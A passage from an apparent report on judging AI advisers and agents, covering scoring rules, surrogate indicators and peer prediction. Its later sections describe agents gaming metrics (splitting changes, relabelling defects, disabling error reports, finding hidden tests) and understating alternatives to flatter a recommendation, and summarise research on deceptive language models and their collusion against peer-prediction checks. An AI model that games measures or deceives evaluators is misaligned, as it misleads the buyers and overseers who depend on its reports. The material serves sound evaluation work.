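The adviser can't change the last term, and the first is smallest when f equals p, so honesty gives the lowest expected score. A similar rule that penalizes the distance between f and x doesn't make honesty the best choice. Under that rule, an adviser who believed 70% would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying 70% and 0.30 for saying 100%.

The logarithmic score is also proper:

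log score = −ln(f) if the event happens, −ln(1 − f) if it doesn't

A lower log score is also better, but the log score penalizes extreme overconfidence much more than the Brier score does. If an adviser gives an event a 1% chance and it happens, the Brier score is 0.98, close to its maximum of 1, while the log score is 4.6. If the adviser had given it a 0% chance, the log score would be infinite.

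Now suppose that the distributor signs on time and regulators approve the products, but sales after a year are only $480,000.

| Forecast | Result | A, Brier | B, Brier | A, log | B, log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distributor signs | Yes | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.36 |
| Products approved | Yes | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| Sales exceed $500,000 | No | 0.49 | 0.16 | 1.20 | 0.51 |
| Average | | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.51 | 0.46 |

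Adviser B is ahead on both scores. But if sales had been $21,000 higher, A would have been far ahead, with an average Brier score of 0.05 to B's 0.20.

B's lead means little. If the results are independent, A's forecasts gave this set of results a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 21.6%, and B's gave it 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 25.2%. If the firm also assumes that one of the two advisers has the right probabilities and starts at even odds, it should now be about 54% confident that the adviser is B.

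Even a long series of forecasts may not be enough to show which of two advisers is more accurate. Suppose one always says 70%, the other always says 60%, and 70% is correct. Each result multiplies the odds in the first adviser's favour by 0.7/0.6 if the event happens and by 0.3/0.4 if it doesn't, and on average it takes about 136 results to reach 19 to 1. At five forecasts per memo and two memos a year, the firm would need almost 14 years. A publisher that records a sales forecast for every manuscript would have enough forecasts within five months, but would still have to wait 18 months for the first sales figures.

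### How advisers can score well without better judgment

An adviser that chooses its own questions can choose easy ones. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) shows that this is a problem even under a proper scoring rule. If a forecaster's average Brier score is 0.09, answering any question with a true probability between 10% and 90% is expected to worsen that average, even if the forecaster knows the probability exactly. Buyers often need the most help with those questions. The firm should write the questions itself, require every adviser to answer all of them, and compare their scores with the score from a simple rule, such as always predicting that nothing changes. It should also collect the answers separately, because an adviser who can see the others' forecasts can do quite well by copying their average.

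An adviser can influence some of the events it forecasts. If Adviser A also negotiates with the distributor, it can make its 90% forecast come true by offering a ruinous discount. A forecast can also change the outcome by prompting people to act. Sempere and Lawsen give the example of Ebola, where the prediction that leads to the fewest deaths may not be the most accurate one. Similarly, if an adviser warns that a competitor will cut its prices, the firm might sign long contracts with its customers, leaving the competitor no reason to cut prices. The warning would be useful but score badly. The firm should treat events under the adviser's control as targets, and record how it responded to each warning.

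People may also disagree about what happened. Sales of "more than $500,000" could mean orders or payments, before or after returns, at the exchange rate on the day of sale or at the end of the year. With sales of $480,000, any of these choices could reverse the result. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) refers to a "clairvoyance test", which a question passes if someone able to see the future could answer it without asking what it means. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, points out that the data needed to settle a long-range question may no longer be available or reliable by the time the forecast is scored. The record should name the source that will settle each forecast, a substitute if that source disappears, and a person with no stake in the answer who will decide unclear cases.

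Another problem is that contests can reward dishonest forecasts, even with a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score, because the reward may depend on rank. Suppose the firm lets its advisers revise their forecasts and promises the next contract to whichever has the lower total Brier score after a year. After two results, A has a total of 0.05 and B has 0.25. If B privately agrees with A that the sales target has a 70% chance of being met, B is certain to lose by forecasting honestly. If B says 40% instead, it wins if the target is missed, which it thinks has a 30% chance of happening.

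Sempere and Lawsen found this incentive in tournaments on the forecasting platform Metaculus that paid only the top few places. They also proved that the scoring rule on another platform, Good Judgment Open, was not proper, because forecasters could sometimes expect a better score by stating a much higher probability than they believed. Competition also discourages people from sharing what they know, and one leading Metaculus forecaster admitted to commenting less for this reason. A buyer can avoid much of this by basing each adviser's pay only on its own score.

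### Writing and settling questions automatically

A firm that needs 136 good forecasts has to write the questions and later find the answers. AI agents can now do most of this. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) started from 2,500 texts, mainly news articles and company revenue forecasts. Agents with web search used them to draft 14,073 questions, each with exact criteria for settling it. Other agents rejected questions that were trivial, ambiguous or hard to settle, and 1,499 remained after duplicates were removed.

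When the answers were due, three agents looked up each one, and a fourth stepped in if they disagreed. Bosse and colleagues had an expert check 100 randomly chosen questions. The expert judged that three should have been annulled because the necessary data weren't available, in one case because a US government shutdown had stopped data collection. From this sample, Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 96% of the questions were sound, compared with about 92% on Metaculus, where people write the questions. They estimate that the agents settled about 95% correctly.

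The remaining errors matter most for confident forecasts. If an adviser gives an event a 95% chance and it happens, but an agent records that it didn't, the adviser's Brier score is 0.90 instead of 0.0025. A buyer should have a person check any result that produces a very bad score.

Settling a question by hand took the expert 13 minutes on average, so all 1,499 would have taken about 325 hours. Automation saves the expert's time, but it can't shorten the wait for outcomes. Bosse and colleagues chose questions that would all resolve within about three months. A buyer's most useful questions will often be about its own sales and costs, which an agent can't look up on the web, so the buyer would have to give the agent access to its accounts.

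### Whether near forecasts predict distant ones

The firm can score its advisers' three-month forecasts long before it can score their 36-month ones. It would like to assume that an adviser who is good at three-month forecasts is also good at 36-month ones.

A large 2022 forecasting tournament offers a partial test. Its 169 participants were experts on threats to humanity and "superforecasters", generalists with excellent forecasting records. They answered 172 questions, some about the next few years and others about the rest of the century. By mid-2025, 38 had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on those 38 questions and how likely they thought various catastrophes were by 2100.

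A buyer couldn't have used the short-term scores to settle the long-term disagreement, because the most accurate participants didn't lean towards either side. Short-term accuracy may still predict long-term accuracy, but nobody yet knows whose long-term forecasts are right. The next group of questions resolves in 2030.

The short-term results also varied by subject. Participants underestimated progress in AI. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. It reached that standard in July 2025. But both groups were too optimistic about green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and it cost $7.50. Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other assuming that current trends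 would continue. The median of all their forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, so a buyer with several advisers may do better to combine their forecasts than to look for the best one.

Tetlock and colleagues scored much longer-range forecasts. In 1988 and 1997, they asked experts and other well-informed people how likely various countries were to become declared nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also asked about changes to national borders. The last of these forecasts resolved in 2022.

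| Subject | Experts' average Brier score | Others' average Brier score | Worsening per extra year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 0.034 | 0.057 | 0.002 |
| Borders | 0.097 | 0.092 | 0.005 |

Experts on nuclear weapons were clearly better than other people at forecasting the weapons' spread, and their advantage extended beyond the near future. Experts on borders had no advantage, and accuracy on borders fell 2.5 times as fast as accuracy on nuclear weapons when forecasts looked further ahead. This gives a buyer some reason to trust an adviser's distant forecasts on a subject where its knowledge has already improved its near ones, but not to extend that trust to other subjects. If Adviser A is good at predicting what Brazilian regulators will do, it may still be poor at predicting what competitors will charge.

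The evidence is thin, as Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge. The two rounds included only 15 nuclear experts, and only three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea) became declared nuclear powers. The researchers also chose subjects that change slowly, to give forecasters a reasonable chance. The experts' lead grew when the researchers rescored the forecasts as if Iran had acquired the bomb, but disappeared when they rescored them as if a nuclear war had happened. Even after 25 years, the scores depended on a few events that might have gone differently.

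Comparing average scores across time ranges can also mislead if the questions aren't equally hard. On Metaculus and a similar site, PredictionBook, the blogger niplav found that forecasts on longer-range questions were, if anything, very slightly more accurate. This may be because people ask easier questions about the distant future. Within a single question, early forecasts were generally worse than late ones.

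The buyer can at least check on the day of delivery whether an adviser's near and distant forecasts are consistent. If an event has the same probability f each year, and the years are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in T years is

1 − (1 − f)^T

An adviser who sees a 10% chance each year that a large foreign competitor will enter Brazil should put the chance over three years at about 27%. If the memo gives 10% for both the first year and the full three years, the adviser should explain why the risk ends after the first year or correct the forecast.

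### Good forecasts and bad advice

An adviser can forecast accurately and still give bad advice. The agent might recommend Brazil to the kitchen-equipment maker and predict its earnings there exactly, even though the firm would have earned more at home. Another adviser might overestimate those earnings, get a bad score, and still be right to recommend Brazil. The scores measure how well each adviser understood the Brazilian market, but judging whether the advice helped requires an estimate of what the firm would have earned without it.

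The firm should therefore also ask for forecasts of the rejected options, including what it would earn at home if it stayed out of Brazil. These forecasts show which comparison the advice depends on, and reviewers can check at delivery whether the figure for home is plausible. But once the firm enters Brazil, only the Brazilian forecasts can be scored against actual results. An agent can therefore make its recommendation look better by understating what the firm would earn at home, without hurting its score.

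## Choosing early indicators of a late result

Nobody can score a forecast of third-year costs until the third year is over. A buyer who must decide sooner needs an early indicator, which is something that can be measured soon and helps predict the late result. The payments company could count the defects in its new system three months after launch and use the count to estimate what the system will cost to maintain in year three. Laboratories use citation counts similarly. Medical researchers have relied on such indicators for decades and call them surrogates.

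### What makes an indicator valid

A surrogate has to do more than move with the late result. Ross Prentice set out a stricter condition in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989): a test of whether a treatment changes the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it changes the true outcome. Write W for whether a case received the work, S for the indicator and Y for the late result. The condition is then essentially

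P(Y | S, W) = P(Y | S)

For anyone who knows the early indicator, also knowing whether an AI did the work must not improve their prediction of the late result. For example, if the indicator is defect count, and a system built by an agent has the same count as one built by people, knowing who built each system should not help predict which will cost more.

The condition fails if the work affects the late result by a route that bypasses the indicator. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that it can also fail without such a route, if something else influences both the indicator and the result. Suppose skilled maintenance teams have always had few defects and low costs, and their costs are low partly because they do everything else well too. An agent that removes defects doesn't make a team more skilled, so costs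 will fall by less than the old records suggest. In the worst case, known as the surrogate paradox, the indicator improves while the late result gets worse.

### The surrogate index

One indicator rarely captures every route. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several into a single prediction. They need old cases whose late results are known, and new cases, some with the work and some without, whose late results haven't arrived yet. The method has three steps:

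1. On the old cases, estimate h(S, X) = E[Y | S, X]. This is the average late result among cases with indicators S and background characteristics X, such as the size of a system, which the work can't affect.
2. Calculate h for each new case.
3. Subtract the average h of the new cases without the work from the average h of those with it.

The answer equals the effect on the late result if three assumptions hold:

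- **Unconfoundedness.** Among new cases with the same background, whether a case received the work is unrelated to how it would have turned out. Random assignment guarantees this.
- **Surrogacy.** This is Prentice's condition, applied to all the indicators together and to cases with the same background.
- **Comparability.** Cases with the same indicators and background have the same spread of late results in the old data as in the new, and the old data include cases like each of the new ones.

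A buyer usually can't test these assumptions when it needs the answer, because the old records don't show who received the work and the new ones don't show the late result.

Athey and colleagues tried the method on a case where they knew the answer. In the late 1980s, a randomised trial in Riverside, California, compared 4,405 welfare recipients in a job-training programme with 1,040 who weren't eligible for it. Over the next nine years, the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. Athey and colleagues learned the link between early and late outcomes from 13,725 people at three other Californian sites, then used it to estimate the programme's effect from Riverside's early data alone. They compared this estimate with a naive one, which assumes that the average effect so far will continue.

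| Quarters of early data | Surrogate index (points) | Naive estimate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 4.9 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 10.4 |
| 6 | 6.1 | 11.7 |
| 12 | 6.5 | 10.8 |

With six quarters of data, the index gave an estimate very close to the true effect, seven and a half years early. The naive estimate was nearly double the true effect, because the programme's effect was large at first and then faded.

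After one quarter, however, the index was badly wrong, and its standard error of only 0.3 points would have made it look very precise. Athey and colleagues could tell that six quarters were enough only because they had the nine-year results. The nine-year average includes the first six quarters, which made the test a little easier. The sites failed a statistical test of comparability even with six quarters of data, although the estimate turned out well. Without the surrogacy assumption, the same data were compatible with anything from an 18.6-point fall in employment to a 12.4-point rise.

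### Predicting maintenance costs

Suppose the payments company has records of many older systems of similar size. From these it estimates

predicted third-year cost = $40,000 + $3,000 × defects in month three + $10,000 × hours per change in month three

Agents then build two rival systems, and the company runs both for three months.

| System | Defects in month three | Hours per change | Predicted third-year cost |
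|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 6 | $130,000 |
| B | 20 | 8 | $180,000 |

A's predicted cost is $50,000 lower, $30,000 of it from fewer defects and $20,000 from quicker changes.

Even if every assumption holds, A may not be the cheaper system. If the actual costs of single systems vary around the prediction with a standard deviation of $40,000, the difference between two systems has a standard deviation of about $57,000 (40,000 × √2). The chance that A is cheaper is then about 81%. Athey and colleagues, by contrast, compare averages over thousands of people, so individual errors largely cancel out.

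Now suppose A is quick to change because each of its parts keeps its own copy of the customer records. In month three the copies still agree. By the third year they no longer match, and staff spend $80,000 a year reconciling them. A costs $210,000 and B costs $180,000, so the company has chosen the more expensive system. It measured both indicators correctly, but neither reflected the cost of reconciling the records.

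The company could have caught this at delivery by counting how many places store the same data, but only if someone had thought to do so.

The relationship between hours and cost in the older systems may also no longer hold. If people made the changes to those systems and an agent now makes them in a tenth of the time, A's figure falls from 6 hours to 0.6 and its predicted cost drops by another $54,000. Some of that saving may be real, but most of it isn't if the third-year cost is mostly staff time spent checking changes and dealing with outages.

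### A drug that improved the indicator

A well-known failure of an early indicator comes from medicine. People who have had a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly if their hearts often produce extra, irregular beats. Several drugs suppress these beats, and the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether the drugs also save lives.

The researchers first gave the drugs to 2,309 patients, according to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989). They then randomly assigned the 1,727 whose irregular beats had subsided to stay on a drug or switch to a placebo. The drugs had therefore already improved the indicator in every patient they compared. After ten months on average, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo (3.0%). The researchers stopped testing those two drugs. A second trial, of the remaining drug, moricizine,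 also ended early because too many patients died of heart problems in their first two weeks on it.

The irregular beats did predict death, but suppressing them didn't prevent it. *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991) reports in its final results that 43 patients on the two drugs had died of irregular heart rhythms, compared with 16 on placebo. The researchers didn't know why. Fainting, heart failure, angina and further non-fatal heart attacks were about equally common in both groups, so a doctor who also tracked these indicators would have been falsely reassured.

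### Early indicators in online experiments

Internet companies can test their indicators much more often. Google wanted to know whether showing more ads would teach people to ignore them. A short experiment can't answer this, and in a long one it is hard to separate what users have learned from the immediate effect of seeing different ads.

In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) isolated the effect of what users learn from the ads they see. They showed one group changed ads for months while a control group saw the usual ones, then showed both groups the same ads. Any remaining difference in how often people clicked had to come from what users had learned. To track the learning as it happened, they also showed the changed ads to other users for a single day and compared them with the group that had been seeing those ads for months.

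Users' willingness to click moved towards a new level along a curve of roughly this form:

learned change after t days = final change × (1 − e^(−kt))

Here k sets how fast users learn. If users take 30 days to make half the final change, a two-week experiment shows only about 28% of the final change.

Hohnhold and colleagues used these studies to predict long-term behaviour from short-term measures. The quality of the ads people had already seen or clicked mattered most, measured by each ad's relevance and the quality of the page it led to. Google then halved the number of ads on its mobile search pages over two years and reports that this was good for both users and the business. But each study took about three months and produced one data point, so even Google had very little data for its model. Several studies also tested similar changes, which can make a model look more accurate than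 it is.

For *Evaluating for the Long Term* (2026), Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues brought together 26 experts, mostly from online platforms. They largely agreed that an effect seldom changes direction over time, and that the simplest indicator, an early measurement of the same outcome, is often hard to improve on. The exceptions tend to involve content quality, pricing and aggressive attempts to raise revenue. For example, when Facebook sent people only the most relevant notifications, they spent less time on the site at first but more after a year.

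An early indicator can agree with the late result in direction and still lead to many wrong decisions. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) compared a surrogate index with two-month results at Netflix. The two agreed about 95% of the time on whether a change had a statistically significant effect, but most changes had none, which made agreement easy. Of the changes that Netflix would have launched based on the index, 79% also passed on the two-month results. The index would have missed 35% of the changes that passed on those results. A buyer choosing an architecture would also have to wait much longer than two months for a result.

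In *Many Hands Make Light Work*, Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026) studied 196 experiments at the delivery company DoorDash and found signs that the usual assumptions fail. The effect of a change followed a different course over time from the outcome itself, so ordinary records of customers' behaviour were a poor guide to that course. Their alternative finds past experiments with similar early effects and learns from how those effects continued, using the first 20 days to predict day 55. This is sensible for a company with hundreds of finished experiments, but the kitchen-equipment maker has nothing comparable.

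Statistical checks may not reveal a bad index either. In *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?*, Chen (2026) randomly hid some of the outcomes from an email-marketing experiment with 64,000 customers. The surrogate index was off by about 25%, and its 95% confidence interval contained the right answer only 7% of the time. A test designed to catch this problem flagged it in only 11% of attempts.

### How optimisation breaks an indicator

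An indicator that worked for years can fail once someone tries to improve it. In the payments company's older systems, quick changes were a by-product of good design. If the company now tells an agent it will judge the system by hours per change, the agent can split every eight-hour change into two four-hour ones. The work takes just as long, but the formula predicts a saving of $40,000. The agent could also lower the defect count by recording defects as feature requests.

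People also game early indicators. An expert consulted by Sigerson and colleagues described "metric gaming", in which a platform notices that users who are active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60, and starts sending a notification every seven days. Day-7 activity rises, but it no longer predicts day-60 activity as it did. Athey and colleagues give the example of clickbait. If past ads were informative, clicks predicted purchases, but an ad designed only to attract clicks can get many without interesting anyone in the product.

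AI makes the problem worse because an agent can try thousands of variations and keep whichever scores best. If a few variations raise the score without improving the system, a thorough search is likely to find them, even if the agent doesn't intend to deceive anyone, and training that rewards the score (users' approval, for example) will reinforce them. The search can also produce indicator values outside the range of the old cases. If every older system had between 5 and 40 defects in month three and the new one has none, we can't tell from the old records whether the agent did superb work or switched off the error reports.

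Some buyers may want to save even more time by using language models to simulate customers. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) points out that this adds a second surrogate. Simulated clicks have to predict real clicks, and real clicks have to predict the long-term result. An agent that has learned what appeals to simulated customers could make simulated clicks a poor predictor of real ones, even if real clicks still predict the long-term result as well as before.

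### Protecting the indicators

Several indicators are harder to game than one. Splitting changes in two lowers the hours per change but not the total hours spent on changes each month, so a company that tracks both will notice. But each extra indicator needs more data. Sigerson and colleagues note that a company learning an index purely from experiments needs at least as many long-run experiments as the index has indicators. It is also hard to explain why a complicated index changed, and managers stop trusting a score that nobody can explain.

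The company can also keep some indicators secret. For example, every few months it might time how long an engineer who has never seen the system takes to make a standard change. Suppose that in the older systems this time fell whenever hours per change fell. If the agent's system scores much better on hours per change but newcomers take just as long to change it, the old relationship probably no longer holds.

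Hiding a test only works for a while, though. The agent may find the test in the company's files or guess it. Even if it doesn't, a company that keeps replacing agents that score poorly on the test will end up with agents that score well, whether or not their systems are cheaper to maintain. The company should therefore change the hidden indicators from time to time, and use them more often to decide what to investigate than to decide which agent to keep.

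The third protection is to recalibrate the index as late results arrive. Chen recommends a method that uses the matured cases, those whose late results are known, to correct the prediction:

corrected effect = actual effect in matured cases + λ × (predicted effect in all cases − predicted effect in matured cases)

The weight λ depends on how well the predictions track the results. Suppose a new design was predicted to save $50,000 per system in the matured cases but saved only $10,000. Across all cases, it is predicted to save $52,000 per system. With λ = 1, the corrected estimate is $12,000.

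Correcting the index is much safer than trusting it as it stands, but saves less time. Chen simulated a six-week experiment in which the indicator was valid. After two and a half weeks, the uncorrected index was as precise as the full results were at the end. The corrected method reached a given precision only about half a week sooner than the results alone. The correction also assumes that the matured cases are a random sample of all cases. The earliest cases to mature often aren't, particularly if the agent has changed since.

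That is a serious limitation when results take three years. In another of Chen's simulations, the indicator's link to the outcome became 40% stronger after the index was built, and the index's 95% confidence interval then contained the true effect only 31% of the time. The company can get an earlier warning by checking whether its month-three indicators predicted first-year costs. If they didn't, the index needs repair, but even an index that passes this check could still miss a problem like A's copied records, which became expensive only later.

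The company should also choose at random which systems to follow for all three years. Sigerson and colleagues warn that platforms tend to end experiments early when the effects are very large, so their long-run records contain few dramatic failures. If the payments company scraps its worst systems after a year and leaves them out of its records, the next version of its formula will underestimate the losses that can follow a bad early sign. It should keep those systems in its records and include the cost of replacing them.

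## Scoring answers against one another with peer prediction

An early indicator needs past cases with known results, and some decisions have no such cases. Suppose the payments company is considering moving all its customer records to a new database for the first time, and asks twenty engineers and AI agents whether the migration will fail. Nobody will learn who was right if the company calls the migration off, and it may have to wait a year to find out if it goes ahead. The company wants to reward careful, honest answers now.

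Peer prediction is a family of methods for scoring answers when they can be compared only with one another. These methods do this without simply rewarding people for saying what everyone else says.

### Why paying for agreement hides knowledge

The simplest method, called output agreement, rewards two people when their answers match. In 2004 Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish used it in a computer game that showed two players the same image and gave them points when they typed the same label. The game paired players at random and banned some words to make collusion harder. It was a cheap way to label images for training AI.

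Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, explains that an output agreement game collects common knowledge at best. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx should type just "lynx", because the other player probably doesn't know the species.

The payments company would have the same problem. If one engineer knows from an earlier job that the new database loses records under heavy load, she will probably match more colleagues' answers by keeping quiet about it. But the company is asking twenty people because one of them may know something like that.

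### Turning each answer into a forecast

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, proposed a score that removes this incentive to keep quiet. They had product reviews in mind, but also cases where an outcome comes too late to motivate the people judging it.

Their numerical example also works for software designs. Suppose half of all designs are sound, and a reviewer forms a good impression of 85% of sound designs and 45% of unsound ones. A reviewer who gets a bad impression should think the design is probably unsound. But good impressions are common even of unsound designs, so there is still a 54% chance that the next reviewer will have one. If the company paid her for agreeing with that reviewer, she should say "good" despite her own bad impression.

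Under peer prediction, the company converts her answer into a forecast of what another reviewer will say. It forecasts a 71% chance that the other reviewer says "good" if she says "good", and a 54% chance if she says "bad". It then scores the forecast against the other reviewer's actual answer with a proper scoring rule, here the logarithmic score without its minus sign, so higher scores (closer to zero) are better.

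| Her answer | Score if the other says "good" | Score if the other says "bad" | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Bad" (honest) | −0.62 | −0.78 | −0.69 |
| "Good" | −0.34 | −1.24 | −0.75 |

An honest report gives her the best expected score because it leads to the 54% forecast, which is the one she believes. She doesn't have to calculate anything, as long as she trusts the company to calculate the forecast properly and expects the other reviewer to be honest. If careful reviewing takes effort, the company can multiply all the scores by a constant large enough to make the effort worthwhile.

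The company has to know a lot to run this scheme, including how often designs are sound and how often reviewers misjudge them. The reviewers must start from the same beliefs. One reviewer's impression must also reveal something about another's, and this condition is easy to get wrong. *Theorist Toolbox* (Koren, 2026) describes a team of AI agents that tried to design a peer-prediction scheme for honest grading. Another agent, acting as reviewer, rejected it because the number used to score each grader was unrelated to what that grader had seen, so the scheme couldn't reward honesty.

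### Rewarding surprisingly common answers

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, doesn't require the company to know the respondents' starting beliefs. It asks each person two questions: what they think, and what share of the others will give each answer. Part of the score rewards accurate predictions about the others. The rest depends on whether an answer is more common than the group predicted:

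score for an answer = log(actual share / predicted share)

Suppose 30% of respondents say the migration will fail, but the group predicted on average that only 15% would say so. (The full method uses a geometric average.) Each person who said it will fail scores log(0.30/0.15) = log 2 = 0.69. Each person who said it will succeed scores log(0.70/0.85) = −0.19.

This works because people's own opinions affect what they expect others to think. An engineer who expects the migration to fail will usually predict more agreement with that view than an engineer who doesn't. She should therefore expect the group's average prediction to be too low, which would make her answer surprisingly common. The lynx expert also benefits, even though few people give the same answer. If 10% of players say "Iberian lynx" and the group predicted 3%, that answer scores 1.20.

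The method rewards people for saying what they believe, and their beliefs can be wrong, so a score of 0.69 doesn't mean the migration will fail. If the pessimists had all read the same mistaken article, they would get the same score.

The original version also needs a large group, a fixed list of answers and respondents who share the same starting beliefs. Lehmann describes a study of long-term energy prices in which the scores went badly wrong, probably because assumptions like these didn't hold. Experts who expected Australian oil prices to rise by 11% to 25% got a high score, and so did those who expected a rise of more than 50%. Experts who expected something in between got a negative score, even though the middle forecast can't be less accurate than both of the others.

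### Why dishonest groups can do well

The proofs behind these methods show that honesty is an equilibrium, meaning nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. There can be other equilibria, and some of them give higher scores than honesty does.

In the design example, honest reviewers average −0.63. If they all say "good" about every design instead, the company still forecasts a 71% chance of "good" and the other reviewer always says "good", so everyone scores −0.34. That is higher than the honest average, but the company learns nothing from the reviews. No reviewer has a reason to stop, because one who honestly said "bad" would score −0.62.

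People do find such equilibria. Lehmann reports an experiment by Gao and colleagues (2014) in which online workers repeatedly played a simple peer-prediction game. They soon coordinated on dishonest answers that paid better, while a control group on fixed pay was more truthful. The experiment was a hard test of peer prediction, since the players could see their possible earnings and had many rounds to learn. It also favoured fixed pay because honesty took no effort, and people have more need of a reward when they must spend a day researching an answer.

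One remedy is to score people across many tasks. The company can reward two reviewers for agreeing about the same design, and subtract how often their answers agree when it compares one reviewer's answer on one design with the other's answer on a different design:

score = agreement on the same design − agreement across different designs

If both reviewers always say "good", they agree 100% of the time, whether about the same design or across different designs, and score zero. With the numbers above, honest reviewers agree 62.5% of the time about the same design and 54.5% of the time across different designs, so they score 0.08, a small reward but more than zero.

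Reviewers can still outscore honest ones without judging the designs. Suppose they all say "good" if a design document is longer than ten pages and "bad" otherwise, and half the documents are longer than that. They agree 100% of the time about the same design and 50% of the time across different ones, so they score 0.5, about six times what honest reviewers get. They don't need to coordinate if long documents impress them all.

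Scoring across tasks also needs many similar tasks. A publisher could use it for manuscripts, but a company planning its first big migration has only one migration to score.

### Peer prediction with language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) adapted peer prediction to language models in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*. Several models answer the same question. In each round, one is the source, another is the target, and a separate model called the expert tries to predict the target's answer. The expert can be much weaker than the models it scores.

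1. The expert sees three earlier questions with the target's answers, which help it learn how the target tends to respond.
2. It estimates the probability of the target's exact answer to the new question.
3. It makes a second estimate with the source's answers to the same questions in view.
4. The source earns a score for how much its answers helped:

log P(target answer | source answer) − log P(target answer)

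If the expert gives the target's answer a probability of 20% without the source and 50% with it, the source scores log(0.5/0.2) = 0.92. If a misleading source lowers the probability to 10%, it scores −0.69. Real answers were hundreds of words long, so the probabilities were far smaller, but the formula is the same. The models take turns in each role, and each model's final score is its average score as a source.

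Subtracting the second term removes the reward for stock answers. If every model always said "good", the expert would predict that without help, and every source would score about zero. A well-informed source also has an advantage over a poorly informed one, because someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong, while someone who gets it wrong can't help the expert predict a better answer.

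Qiu and colleagues prove two theorems about the method. The first is that if all the models have the same starting beliefs, honest answers are an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any model a higher expected payoff. The second is that if starting beliefs differ within limits, honesty is still approximately an equilibrium, provided there are many participants and experts, drawn from the same population.

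Neither theorem rules out a dishonest equilibrium that earns equally high scores. For example, if every model swapped "succeed" and "fail" in all its answers, one model's answers would predict another's just as well. Lehmann points out that no method of this kind can distinguish a truthful group from one that consistently reports the opposite.

### Tests against deceptive models

To see whether the score could be used in training, Qiu and colleagues first trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the answer with the higher peer-prediction score. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 0.135 billion parameters. Training on the grades an ordinary AI judge gave the answers worked less well, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

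Qiu and colleagues also compared how well a judge's grades and peer prediction distinguish honest answers from deceptive ones. When the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times the size of the judge, the judge's grades were worse than random guessing, presumably because convincing lies got good grades. Peer prediction still worked when the deceptive model was more than 100 times the size of the expert. They suggest this is because a weak expert can't solve the problem itself and relies heavily on the source, so a misleading source does more damage to its predictions.

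Most of the deceptive models were following instructions to lie, but the researchers saw the same trend with a model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human approval. That model is closer to what a buyer should worry about.

This result is impressive because most ways of checking an AI's work get harder to trust as the AI becomes more capable relative to the checker. But the method was much less reliable on single questions. Between an honest and a deceptive copy of the same model, the honest copy scored higher on 44% to 81% of questions, depending on the models used. Many of these mistakes can average out over a thousand questions, but that doesn't help a buyer who has only one strategic question.

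A stronger expert didn't help either. In one test, the correlation between peer prediction scores and whether answers were correct was 0.19 with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert and −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter one. Scores from a 7-billion-parameter AI judge had a correlation of 0.24. A company that already has a capable judge it trusts may therefore do better to use that judge.

The method can also fail when too many participants are deceptive. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive models scored lower when there was one of them, but higher when there were two or three. The method worked better with a much smaller expert. Qiu and colleagues leave collusion as an open problem.

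### From exam questions to strategy

All these experiments used questions with known answers, from subjects such as mathematics, medicine and law. The researchers hid the answers from the expert and used them only to check the results. They needed known answers to test the method, but this leaves open whether it works when nobody knows the answer.

The results by subject aren't encouraging for judging strategy memos. The correlation between peer-prediction scores and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but only 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues suspect this is because models' starting beliefs differ less in science and mathematics. Business advisers often disagree about basics, such as whether a small firm should expand abroad, so a strategy memo is probably closer to the humanities than to mathematics.

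Honest models can also report only the information they have. Suppose the kitchen-equipment maker asks five agents whether to enter Brazil. If one has found that the main distributor is close to bankruptcy, a good peer-prediction score would encourage it to report this very useful fact. But none of the agents has reliable information about how competitors will respond over the next three years, so all five could answer honestly, get good scores and be wrong.

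The same limit applies to judging research directions. Another difficulty is that a researcher with a really original idea may be the only one who sees why it matters. Her answer then does little to help predict what her colleagues will say, so she gets a low score even if she is right. The truth serum would reward her if a few others unexpectedly shared her view, but not if she were alone.

A strategy memo's wording could also affect its score. If two memos follow the same consulting template, reading one helps an expert predict the other's sentences, whatever the memos recommend. *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (2025) describes a related method that doesn't need the probability of every word, so it works with commercial models that don't reveal those probabilities. The paper also warns that AI evaluators can be biased, especially when they share training data with the models they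 evaluate.

### When models make the same mistakes

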